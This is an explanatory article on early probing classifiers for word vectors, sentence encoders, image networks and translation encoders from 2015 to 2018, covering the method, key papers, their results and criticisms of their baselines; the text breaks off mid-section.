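# Early probing classifiers for neural networks and sentence encoders, 2016 to 2018

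## What is a probing classifier, and why did researchers start using one?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The network has already been trained, usually for a different task, and the researcher leaves it unchanged. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, researchers usually conclude that the network's internal numbers contain information about it. Researchers developed the method between 2015 and 2018, mostly on language networks and in parallel on image networks. These networks had become good at translating and classifying, but nobody could interpret their internal numbers.

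### Words and sentences as lists of numbers

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the right answers. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called vectors. Nobody decides in advance what each number in a vector should represent.

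The simplest case is a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that stands for one word. The word2vec software, which researchers at Google released in 2013, adjusts each word's vector so that it helps predict the words around that word in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors.

Sentences are harder to represent than words because they vary in length, while most classifiers need an input of fixed size. A sentence vector represents a whole sentence as a list of numbers of fixed length, and the network or procedure that produces it is called an encoder. The simplest encoder averages the vectors of the words. This loses word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" get the same vector.

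A recurrent network keeps track of order by taking in one word at a time. After each word it computes a new hidden state, a vector that depends on the current word and on the hidden state before it. In the basic version the rule is

hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the vector of the word at position t, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, W, U and b are weights, and tanh squashes every result into the range from −1 to 1. The hidden state after the last word can serve as the sentence vector. Because each step recomputes the whole state, basic recurrent networks tend to lose what came early in the sentence. Two refinements, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every word. In a GRU the new state is (1 − u) times the old state plus u times a freshly computed candidate, so a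 position whose gate u stays near 0 keeps its old value. An LSTM uses more gates and carries a second vector along as its memory.

A recurrent encoder also needs a task to train on. One common choice is autoencoding, in which the encoder turns a sentence into a single vector and a second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the sentence from that vector alone. Researchers train both networks together, then discard the decoder and keep the encoder. This requires no labeled data, and because the decoder can succeed only if the vector holds much of the sentence, the vector looks like a promising general-purpose summary.

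A probe's classifier can be linear or a multilayer perceptron. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and chooses a class based on the total. With several classes, it computes one total per class and picks the largest. A multilayer perceptron first computes at least one layer of intermediate sums and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each, which lets it learn rules that no single weighted sum can express. For example, if a vector belongs to class A when exactly one of its first two numbers is positive, a positive first number counts for A or against it depending on the second number. A linear classifier can't learn this rule because it gives the first number a fixed weight, but a small multilayer perceptron can.

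### The method, step by step

If the property is verb tense, for example, the question is whether sentence vectors encode that "The shopkeeper locked the door" is in the past tense and "The shopkeeper locks the door" is in the present.

1. Train a network f on its own task, for instance translating English into French.
2. Freeze f, so that none of its weights change from here on.
3. Run a set of sentences through f and collect the vector h that it computes for each.
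4. Label every sentence with the property z, here "past" or "present".
5. Train a classifier g to predict z from h. It receives the vector and never the sentence.
6. Score g on sentences held back from its training, usually by the share it gets right.

If the test set has equal numbers of examples in each tense, random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. If the classifier g reaches 90%, something in the representation h must vary with tense.

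The network f is frozen because training the probe g would otherwise change it. The probe's errors would feed back into the network's weights, and the network would start to learn tense to reduce those errors. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and took care that the probes did not affect the network they measured.

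In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a tense task of this kind with 100,000 training sentences, labelled by an automatic parser. They made sure that no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences. Otherwise g could memorise that whatever pattern "locked" leaves in the vector means "past", and score well without finding anything general about tense.

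The network f maps an input x to an output y and computes h on the way, and the probe g maps h to a guess at z. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that the final score depends on four things: the network, the probe, the data that trained the network and the data that trained the probe. He imagines an experiment that ends with a score of 87.8, which cannot be judged high or low on its own.

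### The complaint about downstream tasks

Researchers usually judged sentence vectors by using them as input for practical tasks, called downstream tasks, such as sentiment classification or document retrieval, and comparing the scores of different encoders. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, objected that these comparisons were very coarse and revealed little about the kind of information in the vectors. For example, an encoder could score well on sentiment whether its vectors recorded who did what to whom or little more than whether the word "dreadful" occurred.

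Shortcuts in the test data made this worse. In SICK, a widely used collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, cited a finding that just detecting a negation identifies 86.4% of the contradictions. An encoder could therefore do well on those pairs without combining word meanings into a sentence meaning. Conneau and colleagues added that even when a system correctly recognises a line from a film review as subjective, it is hard to tell how the system, or a human reader, reached that answer.

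A probe works much like a downstream test, since both train a classifier on vectors, but they differ in the property the classifier predicts. In early probing work, researchers chose properties simple enough that a classifier's success had few possible explanations, and they could then build data sets that ruled out some of those.

### Two forerunners on single words

Belinkov names two papers from September 2015 as perhaps the first to fit the scheme. Both appeared at the same conference in Lisbon and probed the vectors of single words.

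*What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) was motivated by results from parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Adding word vectors had improved a parser's score by up to half a percentage point, and by up to four points when the parser had no part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on). The vectors presumably stood in for the missing grammatical information, but the score could not show what they contained.

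Köhn tested for this directly. Using word vectors made by six methods in seven languages (Basque, English, French, German, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish), he trained linear classifiers to predict up to seven properties of a word from its vector alone: its part of speech, the part of speech of the word it depends on, the type of that dependency, and its gender, case, number and tense. He compared each score with a baseline and an approximate upper bound. The baseline was the score from always guessing the most common class. The upper bound was the score from giving each word its own most frequent label. A classifier that sees only the vector can't always be right, because a word like "put" has the same vector whatever its tense in a given sentence.

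The better vectors came close to the ceiling on all tasks. Part of speech was the easiest to recover, with 94.4% accuracy for the skip-gram version of word2vec. Among gender, case, number and tense, the vectors aligned best with tense, though Köhn warned that the floor is fairly high for some of these properties because they have few classes. With vectors of 200 numbers, four methods averaged between 80% and 82% across tasks, and the popular GloVe method averaged about ten points less. When Köhn cut the vectors to ten numbers, those trained on grammatical neighbours instead of adjacent words lost about 8 points, and the others lost 16 or more.

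Köhn also gave a geometric reason for choosing a linear classifier. A linear classifier divides the space of vectors into one convex region per class, which means that if two vectors fall in the "past" region, so does every point on the straight line between them. Each class's total changes at a constant rate along that line, so a class that has the highest total at both ends has the highest total all the way along. High accuracy then implies that the words of a class lie together in one such region, which he considered a fairly strong statement about the space. The statement is weaker for a property with two values, because each region is then just one side of a flat boundary.

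In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) looked for facts about the world instead of grammar. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear method, to predict entries in FreeBase, an online database of facts, from word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. The countries had 707 numeric attributes, such as fertility rates and national income, and 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank. They tested on countries and cities left out of training entirely.

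Predictions of countries' yes-or-no attributes were 90% accurate. The baseline was 86%, because most attributes are false of most countries, and a ceiling model that received the FreeBase entries themselves as input reached 96%. For numeric attributes, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each prediction landed from its correct place in the ranking of all countries, as a fraction of the list. The average error was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for the baseline and 0.14 for the ceiling model. Overall, they reported an error reduction of around 30%.

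The team's probe predicted latitude and longitude best. It also did well on telephone calling codes, which look arbitrary but follow geography: codes beginning with 2 are mostly African. Its predictions were worse than the floor for numeric ISO country codes, which roughly follow the alphabet. The team's explanation was that a vector built from surrounding words can only hold information that affects how people write about a place. Predictions of government debt as a share of GDP also fell below the floor, even though people certainly write about debt. The team attributed this to a shortage of examples, since the typical debt attribute had values for only 24 countries. A low score can therefore come from the vector or from the data used to train the probe.

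### The papers of 2016 and their names

In 2016, within a few months, several groups extended the idea from single words to whole sentences and to the inner states of networks. Adi's team posted their preprint in August, with tests of sentence length, word content and word order that they called "auxiliary prediction tasks". On 12 August, at a workshop in Berlin, Ettinger and colleagues proposed "probing" sentence vectors for meaning, such as who performs an action. They cited the work of Gupta's team and studies that decode brain activity as precedents. Alain and Bengio posted their "linear classifier probes" for image networks in October. The same year, Shi, Padhi and Knight looked for grammar in the hidden states of translation systems. In December, at a workshop in Barcelona, *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016) introduced that term for probes that test which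 procedure a recurrent network follows when it does arithmetic.

The same three researchers, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, published a longer journal version, *Visualisation and ‘Diagnostic Classifiers’ Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, online in November 2017 and in print in April 2018. Also in 2018, Conneau and colleagues credited the approach to Shi's and Adi's teams and called it "probing tasks".

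For a while, researchers used different names for the same method. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, wrote of "auxiliary prediction task classifiers". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used "diagnostic classification", a term associated with their co-authors Hupkes and Zuidema, and classified the work of Adi's and Conneau's teams as "auxiliary task". All of these papers train a classifier g to predict z from the vectors h that a frozen f produces. By 2021, Belinkov, a co-author of the Adi paper, was calling them all "probing classifiers".

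### Three inferences from a score

A probe delivers a number, and the early papers drew three kinds of conclusion from it.

If a probing classifier succeeds, the property it predicts is encoded in the sentence's vector, also called an embedding. For example, Conneau and colleagues wrote that if the tense classifier succeeds, the encoder is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates".

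Adi and colleagues' basic premise was that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a sentence's vector, the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a form that would be useful given how people are likely to use the vector.

The most ambitious claim is that a probe's success shows how the network works. Veldhoen and colleagues reasoned that if a simple linear probe can recover the intermediate results of a particular procedure from the hidden states, this "supports the hypothesis that these values are in fact computed by the original model". The claim is ambitious because it concerns what the network f does with the information, and the probe g is not part of f.

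## What do linear classifiers on each layer of an image network measure?

An image classifier turns pixels into one probability per class, such as one for each of the ten digits, using anywhere from a few layers to more than a hundred. To study the intermediate layers, Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer and trained it on the same labels as the network. Plotting these classifiers' errors from input to output shows how much easier or harder each layer makes the problem.

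The machine learning conference ICLR listed their October 2016 preprint among its 2017 workshop posters. Most readers today see a 2018 revision, which differs a good deal from the original. In 2016 the pair had results only for small networks, and they reported that training about 20 probes for every saved copy of a large network was "absolutely impossible". The revision added results for the large networks ResNet-50 and Inception v3.

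### How the probe on one layer works

If hₖ is the vector that the network computes at layer k, the probe on that layer computes

p = softmax(Wₖ·hₖ + bₖ)

Wₖ holds one row of weights per class and bₖ one constant per class, so the expression in brackets gives every class j a score sⱼ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

softmax(s)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

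Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training looks for the Wₖ and bₖ that minimize the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct class, averaged over all examples. For one example whose correct class is y, this comes to

loss = log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) − s_y

This loss is convex, which means that its graph curves upward like a bowl. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a convex function of the scores, and subtracting the linear term s_y keeps it convex. The scores are linear in Wₖ and bₖ, so the loss is convex in those parameters too, and averaging over examples preserves this. Because the loss is convex, if no small change to the weights reduces it, no large change does either.

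The network's own training has no such guarantee, and two runs from different random starts can end in different places. The guarantee matters when comparing layers, because if layer 6 scores better than layer 5, the reason cannot be that the probe on layer 5 got stuck. Alain and Bengio wrote that the concept of a probe makes sense only if the probe is the best possible linear classifier, or very close to it. Several people had suggested probes with more than one layer, but Alain and Bengio thought this premature because it would give up convexity. Convexity only concerns the training examples, however, and a probe with many weights can still fit chance patterns in them. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they therefore used 10,000 separate images to decide when to stop training each probe.

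Alain and Bengio kept the probe's errors from changing the network by using a command in the TensorFlow software that stops backpropagation at hₖ. Backpropagation is the calculation that carries corrections backward from an error to the weights. Updating only the probe's weights has the same effect. They drew this barrier as a diode, the electronic component that lets current through in one direction. With the barrier in place, a researcher can attach probes while the network is still learning and watch the curve change.

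A full probe on a very large layer needs an impractical number of weights. One of the probed points in Inception v3 has 426,320 numbers, and the network was training on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, so a full probe there would need over 426 million weights. Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random selection of 1,000 numbers from its layer, which cut the weights to about a million. This favors small layers, since a layer with 4,000 numbers keeps a quarter of them and the largest keeps fewer than one in 400. They conceded that they had found no simple fair solution, but 13 of the 17 probed points had more than 100,000 numbers, so most comparisons were between layers of roughly similar size. ResNet-50 had already finished training, so they ran the images through it once and stored the vectors on disk, which let them read 6,000 examples per second instead of computing 100.

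### The error curves

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Alain and Bengio's network for it had two convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the image, followed by two ordinary layers. Before training, when the weights were still random, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% along the network. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. After ten passes through the training data, the error fell at every step except for a small kink at one of the ordinary layers.

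A falling curve therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. Random layers probably help because their pattern detectors, followed by a ReLU, produce many different non-linear summaries of the image, which give a linear classifier more to work with than the raw pixels. Random layers can also make the classifier's error worse. In the 2016 text, Alain and Bengio took artificial data with two classes that a linear classifier could separate perfectly and passed it through 32 random layers of 128 numbers each. Averaged over 100 runs, the probe error rose from almost zero at the input toward 50%, the error rate of random guessing. They called this "garbage forwardprop, garbage backprop" and offered it as one reason why very deep networks are hard to train, because corrections calculated from useless vectors are also useless. The effect of random layers on a score depends on the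 data and the architecture, so researchers have to measure it in each case, as later work on untrained language encoders did.

ResNet-50 is a much larger network that sorts ImageNet photos into 1,000 classes. On images held back from training, the probe on its raw input was wrong 99% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The probe on the last block of layers was wrong 31% of the time. Between these two, the error fell from each probe to the next with one exception, a rise from 76% to 77%.

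After two weeks of training, the linear classifiers' error in Inception v3 also fell smoothly from input to output. To help training, the network's designers had added a side branch partway along that makes its own prediction. Alain and Bengio found that this branch was slightly ahead of the main output while the network was learning.

### Diagnosing a network with a dead half

Alain and Bengio also built a 128-layer network for the easy MNIST task. They expected problems because, in their experience, training began to break down at about 64 layers. The network became trainable when they added a skip connection, which carried the input directly to layer 64. They expected the network to use its upper half first and thought it might then start using the lower half.

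The probes showed that this never happened. Even after long training, a linear classifier could not read the digit from layers 1 to 63, although their weights were not zero. The network's overall error still went down, so somebody watching only the error would have assumed that all was well. Alain and Bengio concluded that the network ignored those layers, which is very plausible here. Cutting the link between layers 63 and 64 would test this directly.

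In 2016 they also got the same network to learn without the skip connection, by attaching extra classifiers at every 16th layer and including their errors in the network's training. Unlike probes, these classifiers were meant to influence the training. Probes on all the layers showed that, for most of the training, the error at a layer fell only after it had fallen at the layer before.

### Why later layers do better with less information

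These curves seem to conflict with a basic theorem. Mutual information, written I(Y; A), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about Y. If Y is the label and Aₖ the vector at layer k, the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; Aₖ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; Aₖ)

The network computes Aₖ₊₁ from Aₖ alone, so Aₖ₊₁ cannot contain any information about the label that Aₖ lacks. Aₖ cannot be recovered from Aₖ₊₁ if the layer maps different inputs to the same output. In Alain and Bengio's example, no layer can hold more information about whether a photo of the savannah contains a lion than the photo itself. If probes measured mutual information, their scores could not improve with depth.

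A small example shows how both facts can hold. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The inputs determine the label, but the best linear classifier gets only three of the four combinations right, an error of 25%. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). It leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged and turns both (0, 0) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). The two new numbers add up to the label, so a linear classifier now makes no mistakes. The layer still loses information about the input, which falls from 2 bits to 1.5 because (0, 0) and (1, 1) can no longer be told apart. The information about the label stays at 1 bit.

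The improvement is in linear separability. Classes are linearly separable if a linear classifier can sort their vectors without error, and the error of the best linear classifier measures how far a layer is from that. Alain and Bengio therefore proposed to replace the usual notion of information with "immediate suitability for a linear classifier". They illustrated this with a picture of a lion beside the same image file printed as rows of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. Later critics disagreed about whether a probe should measure mutual information or ease of extraction.

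Training pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, because the network's final step is itself a linear classifier followed by a softmax. Alain and Bengio called the rise in separability at earlier layers "purely an indirect consequence" of this pressure. That does not explain why the rise is so steady, since a network could in principle leave the classes linearly inseparable until just before the end. They acknowledged this and wrote that the near-perfect regularity deserved a deeper investigation.

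### An earlier version from 2011

Montavon, Braun and Müller had reported the same trend five years earlier in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (2011). They compared images at each layer with a Gaussian kernel, a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearby vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. They then found the main directions in which the images varied by this measure, kept the leading d, and fitted a linear classifier to those alone. Repeating this for different values of d gave an error curve for each layer, which showed how low the error could go and how few directions were enough, whereas a linear classifier probe gives one error per layer.

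Montavon and colleagues used 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 small grayscale photos of objects from the CIFAR collection. They trained a plain multilayer perceptron, a multilayer perceptron that had first learned from the images without labels, and a convolutional network. Later layers generally reached lower errors with fewer directions, but the layers where the error fell varied a lot. On the digits, much of the improvement came in the first layers of the plain network and in the last layer of the other two. On the photos, the plain network improved mainly in its last layer, while the other two improved earlier. Raising the learning rate, which sets how large each training adjustment is, also moved the improvement on the digits toward the early layers. The layer where the error drops therefore depends on the architecture and the training settings, and a researcher should be careful about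 treating it as the place where the network performs a task.

They also tested the layers on labels that the networks had not learned from. They trained each network to detect vertically flipped images, then measured how well its layers separated the digits or objects. The plain network's layers did not improve the separation, but the first layers of the other two networks did.

### From training labels to other properties

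Language researchers nearly always run something like that last test, probing for labels the network was not trained to predict. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same labels as their networks, so there was good reason to expect them to succeed at the last layer, and the open question was how the network got there. A translation network never receives a label for verb tense, so it is more surprising if a probe finds tense in its vectors, and nothing in the training requires the probe's score to keep rising up to the last layer.

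In current language models, separability often doesn't keep rising through the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including text classification and clustering. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialized for the model's original training task. This fits Alain and Bengio's explanation that separability rises because the final classifier needs it, but it also means that the steady rise they found is not a general rule about depth.

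Alain and Bengio drew fairly modest conclusions. They presented a conceptual tool, an observation about linear separability and a way to spot certain faults, though they also hoped to clarify the "roles and dynamics" of layers. Some later descriptions credited the probes with more. *Network Dissection* (2017), a study of single units in image networks, said they analyzed the information dynamics among layers and their effect on the final prediction.

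A probe on a frozen network plays no part in the prediction, so its score can't measure such an effect. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that used layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and infers that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" by that point. The score supports only the claim that a linear classifier can separate the true statements in that test set from the false ones at layer 12.

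Engineers also use the curves to decide which layers of a model to delete. In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) adapted the language models BERT and Gemma to find security flaws in C and C++ programs, deleting layers first to save computing time. They trained a probe on every layer to predict simple features of the code, such as its number of lines. They then found the layer with the best accuracy across features and data sets, removed everything above it and trained what was left to find the flaws. They report that they could remove a third of BERT's 24 layers and 13 of Gemma's 18 without losing precision, and that the probes took about 143 seconds to compute.

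Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues call these classifiers linear probes, but they are multilayer perceptrons. This may be harmless when the aim is to choose where to cut the model, because the team can check the choice by testing the shortened model. But a high score no longer shows that the property is linearly separable at that layer, because the probe's hidden layers may have done part of the separating. Training the probe is also no longer a convex problem.

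## Did translation encoders learn grammar without being taught it?

Machine translation was an early test case for probing because translation networks learn only from sentences paired with their translations, with no grammatical labels. Researchers had spent more than a decade building grammatical trees into translation software, on the theory that sentences are hierarchies of phrases rather than flat strings of words. But by 2016, neural networks trained on flat strings were beating those systems in translation competitions, as Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) recount in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*.

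One possible explanation was that the networks had picked up grammar as a by-product of learning to translate, since accurate translation sometimes depends on it. In French, the adjective in "The letters that the shopkeeper wrote were long" has to agree with "letters", even though "shopkeeper" is nearer. A system that consistently gets this right must be sensitive to something like the subject of the sentence.

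### Voice, tense and parse trees

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight trained two LSTM encoders to translate English, one into French and the other into German. For comparison, they trained three more encoders, the first of which was an ordinary autoencoder. The second was an autoencoder that reproduced sentences with shuffled words, so it had no normal word order to learn from. The third learned to convert a sentence into its parse tree, written as a string of brackets and labels, and showed what such a network could do when taught grammar directly.

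They froze each encoder and trained logistic regression on its vectors to predict five properties. Three described the whole sentence: voice (active or passive), tense, and the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree. Conneau and colleagues, who later reused the phrase-sequence task, give the example of a sentence about letters appearing on a screen, which splits into an adverb phrase ("Then"), a long noun phrase and a verb phrase ("appeared"). For this task, the classifier chose among the 19 most common sequences and "other". The other two properties described single words: the part of speech, and the type of the smallest phrase containing the word.

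For voice, always guessing "active" was right 82.8% of the time. The classifier reached 92.8% on vectors from the English-to-French encoder, which removes more than half of the baseline's errors. On vectors from the autoencoder it reached 82.7%, no better than guessing. Word-level properties such as part of speech were easier to predict from the lower layer, and properties of the whole sentence were easier to predict from the upper one.

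Five labels cover only a small part of grammar, so Shi and colleagues also tried to recover whole parse trees. They froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to write out the tree from the encoder's vectors. The translation encoders yielded much better trees than the autoencoders, though worse ones than the encoder trained to parse. Shi and colleagues concluded that translation encoders capture both local syntax, such as word classes and small phrases, and global syntax, such as the sentence's overall structure. The trees were less reliable in details such as which word a phrase attaches to. For example, the last phrase attaches to "locked" in "locked the door with a key", but to "door" in "locked the door with a crack".

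A decoder trained on thousands of trees can learn what English trees usually look like, whatever vectors it receives, so the quality of its trees overstates what the encoder contributes. Comparing encoders is more informative, because the tree decoders for the autoencoders had the same chance to learn typical trees.

### What the autoencoders rule out

The comparison with the autoencoder makes the voice result much more convincing. The autoencoder and the translation encoder were the same type of network, both read English, and their vectors went to the same type of classifier, so the ten-point gap is likely due to the task of translating.

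However, the autoencoder's vectors may still encode voice despite its score. A decoder needs the words and their order to rebuild "The door was locked by the shopkeeper", and these determine the voice. A good autoencoder must therefore pass that information on, but in a form that logistic regression can't use. As with Alain and Bengio's image layers, the score measures how easily a classifier can extract the information, and learning to translate makes voice easier to extract than learning to copy does.

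It is also unclear what the classifier detects. English passives contain a form of "be" and often the word "by", so a classifier could do well by detecting those words, even if the vector didn't record who did what to whom. Conneau and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether Shi and colleagues had controlled for sentence length, or for words that appeared in both the training and test sentences. They also noted that Shi and colleagues had much smaller training sets, which limited them to logistic regression.

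Sentence length probably doesn't explain the translation encoders' lead, because Conneau and colleagues could predict length more accurately from an autoencoder (99.3%) than from an English-to-French encoder of the same design (83.5%). Word overlap is a more serious problem. In their test of which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, a classifier was right 55.6% of the time with the translation encoder and 23.3% with the autoencoder. If telltale words are easier to read from translation vectors, they could produce a gap like the one Shi and colleagues found. The translation encoder still led on Conneau and colleagues' tense task, which excludes such overlap for the target verbs, but only by 88.1% to 84.3%, with a multilayer perceptron as the classifier.

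Shi and colleagues also did not test an untrained encoder, which would have shown how much of the score came from the architecture alone. Zhang and Bowman later made this comparison.

### Word forms in Arabic, German, French and Czech

English words change their form very little. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, studied languages with richer morphology, where the form of a word carries more grammatical information. They trained two-layer LSTM networks to translate TED talks from Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and from Arabic into Hebrew and German.

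These networks used attention, which gives the decoder a newly weighted average of the encoder's hidden states for all the source words each time it produces a word. Belinkov and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech or full morphological tag from the hidden state at that word. A full morphological tag combines features such as gender, number and case, and the Arabic data had 1,969 of them. A linear classifier scored lower but showed similar trends.

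Grammatical tags could be predicted much more accurately from character-based networks than from word-based ones. A word-based network starts from one learned vector per word and never receives the spelling, while a character-based network computes each word's vector from its letters. In networks translating into English, switching from words to characters raised part-of-speech accuracy from 80.3% to 93.7% on hand-labelled Arabic text and from 87.7% to 94.6% on German. Accuracy on the full Arabic tags rose from 67.7% to 81.7%. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew network, part-of-speech accuracy rose by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points for words missing from the training data.

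Some of this information is visible in a word's spelling. Arabic writes "the" as the prefix "Al-" and marks many plurals with a suffix, so a classifier may just be detecting traces of those letters in the hidden state. But the encoder also seems to add information. For German with character input, accuracy rose from 92.0% on the word vectors before they entered the encoder to 95.2% after its first layer, where a word's vector can also reflect neighboring words.

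The second layer didn't improve tagging accuracy, which fell from 95.2% to 94.6% for German and from 95.9% to 95.6% for French. But it did improve translation, by up to 1.1 BLEU points, with the largest gain from Arabic to Hebrew. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers deal with word structure and higher layers with meaning, although they had not yet tested for meaning.

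They also varied the target language while keeping the Arabic training sentences identical. Tagging accuracy was highest when the target was English, then German, then Hebrew. This is the reverse of what one might expect if a target language with rich morphology forced the encoder to record more about Arabic word forms. They attributed the result to English being an easier target, which lets the network learn to translate better and form better vectors in the process.

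An Arabic autoencoder complicated this explanation. It reproduced its sentences almost perfectly and so had by far the highest BLEU score, but its vectors were worse for tagging than those of the translation networks. The same happened in German, where part-of-speech accuracy was 93.5% for a network translating into English, 92.7% for one translating into Arabic and 89.3% for an autoencoder. Attention may help explain why. It lets the decoder draw on the hidden state of every word, so an autoencoder can copy a sentence one word at a time and gains little from recording each word's grammatical role. Removing attention from the Arabic-to-English network lowered its encoder's tagging accuracy from 89.6% to 74.1%.

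Belinkov and colleagues treated the classifier's accuracy as a "proxy" for the quality of the vectors. Their results show that this is a narrow measure of quality. The second layer improved translation but made tagging slightly worse, and the autoencoder was excellent at its own task but poor at tagging.

### A tougher baseline

A follow-up by largely the same team, *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018; first presented at a conference in 2017), tested the suggestion that higher layers hold meaning. The team trained four-layer networks on two million sentences from United Nations documents. One network was an English autoencoder, and the others translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish. A classifier then predicted 34 part-of-speech tags and 66 semantic tags.

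The semantic tags distinguish uses of a word that share a part of speech. In "Sarah bought herself a book" the pronoun is reflexive, and Spanish would use "se". In "Sarah herself bought a book" it adds emphasis, and Spanish would use "misma". Distinguishing the two uses would therefore help a system translate the pronoun correctly.

The team also criticized the baseline used in earlier work, including their own. Both Shi and colleagues and the morphology study had compared their part-of-speech scores with the score from always guessing the most common tag in the whole data set, which is easy to beat. The new baseline gave each word the tag it had most often in the training data. Köhn had used the same kind of lookup as a ceiling for fixed word vectors, but it is a baseline for an encoder because a hidden state can also reflect context.

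| Accuracy in % | Part of speech | Semantic tag |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 92.0 | 82.0 |
| Translation networks, word vectors only | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Translation networks, layer 1 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Translation networks, layer 4 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Autoencoder, layer 1 | 89.4 | 84.5 |
| Autoencoder, layer 4 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| Network trained directly on the tags | 95.6 | 91.4 |

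The translation rows are averages over the five target languages. The translation encoders reach 92% accuracy on part of speech, but a lookup table does just as well. On semantic tags, the encoders beat the lookup table by about six points.

The encoders still seem to have used some context for parts of speech. On bare word vectors, the classifier did worse than the lookup, but it gained four points at layer 1, where information about earlier words becomes available. These encoders read only from left to right, and the next word often determines a word's part of speech: "light" is an adjective in "a light bag" and a noun in "a light went out". When Belinkov and colleagues used encoders that read in both directions, accuracy at layer 1 rose to 93.3%, a little above the lookup, and semantic tagging reached 91.9% at layer 4.

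There is only weak evidence that higher layers are better at meaning. The average semantic score rose by six points from the word vectors to layer 1, but by only 0.4 points from layer 1 to layer 4. The smaller gain was statistically significant for every target language except Chinese. It was largest for discourse relations, such as whether "and" joins two clauses or two words, and whether a comma introduces a description of the noun before it. These often depend on a long stretch of the sentence. Layer 1 was better for words such as "must", "may" and "not", probably because there are so few of them that a classifier can memorize their tags.

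The effect of the target language mostly disappeared. Apart from Chinese, which did slightly worse, the target languages differed by only about half a point. When the team cut the training data to 200,000 sentences, close to the size of the earlier TED data, differences of one to two points came back. Small training sets may therefore partly explain the advantage of English as a target in the morphology study.

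In their larger 2019 study, Belinkov and colleagues used a linear classifier and character-based encoders and again compared the scores with a per-word lookup. This time part-of-speech accuracy was higher than the baseline, at 95.8% against 90.1% for English and 94.0% against 88.4% for German. The two results are compatible because a character-based encoder can use the ending of a new word that the lookup table lacks, and because the classifier received the vectors of all layers and both reading directions at once.

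The 2019 study also tested grammatical relations. Given two words known to be linked, the classifier predicted their relation, such as subject or object. Higher layers did better when the words were farther apart. The task leaves out a large part of parsing, which is determining which words are linked.

### Later tests of source syntax

Part-of-speech tags contain little information about sentence structure, so an encoder that fails to beat a lookup on them may still have learned syntax. In *Encodings of Source Syntax*, Chang and Rafferty (2020) tested phrase labels against the tougher baseline. They trained four-layer LSTM networks to translate English into the same five languages, plus an autoencoder, and predicted the labels above each word in the parse tree. In "The shopkeeper locked the door", the word "door" is a noun, its parent is the noun phrase "the door", its grandparent is the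 verb phrase "locked the door" and its great-grandparent is the whole sentence.

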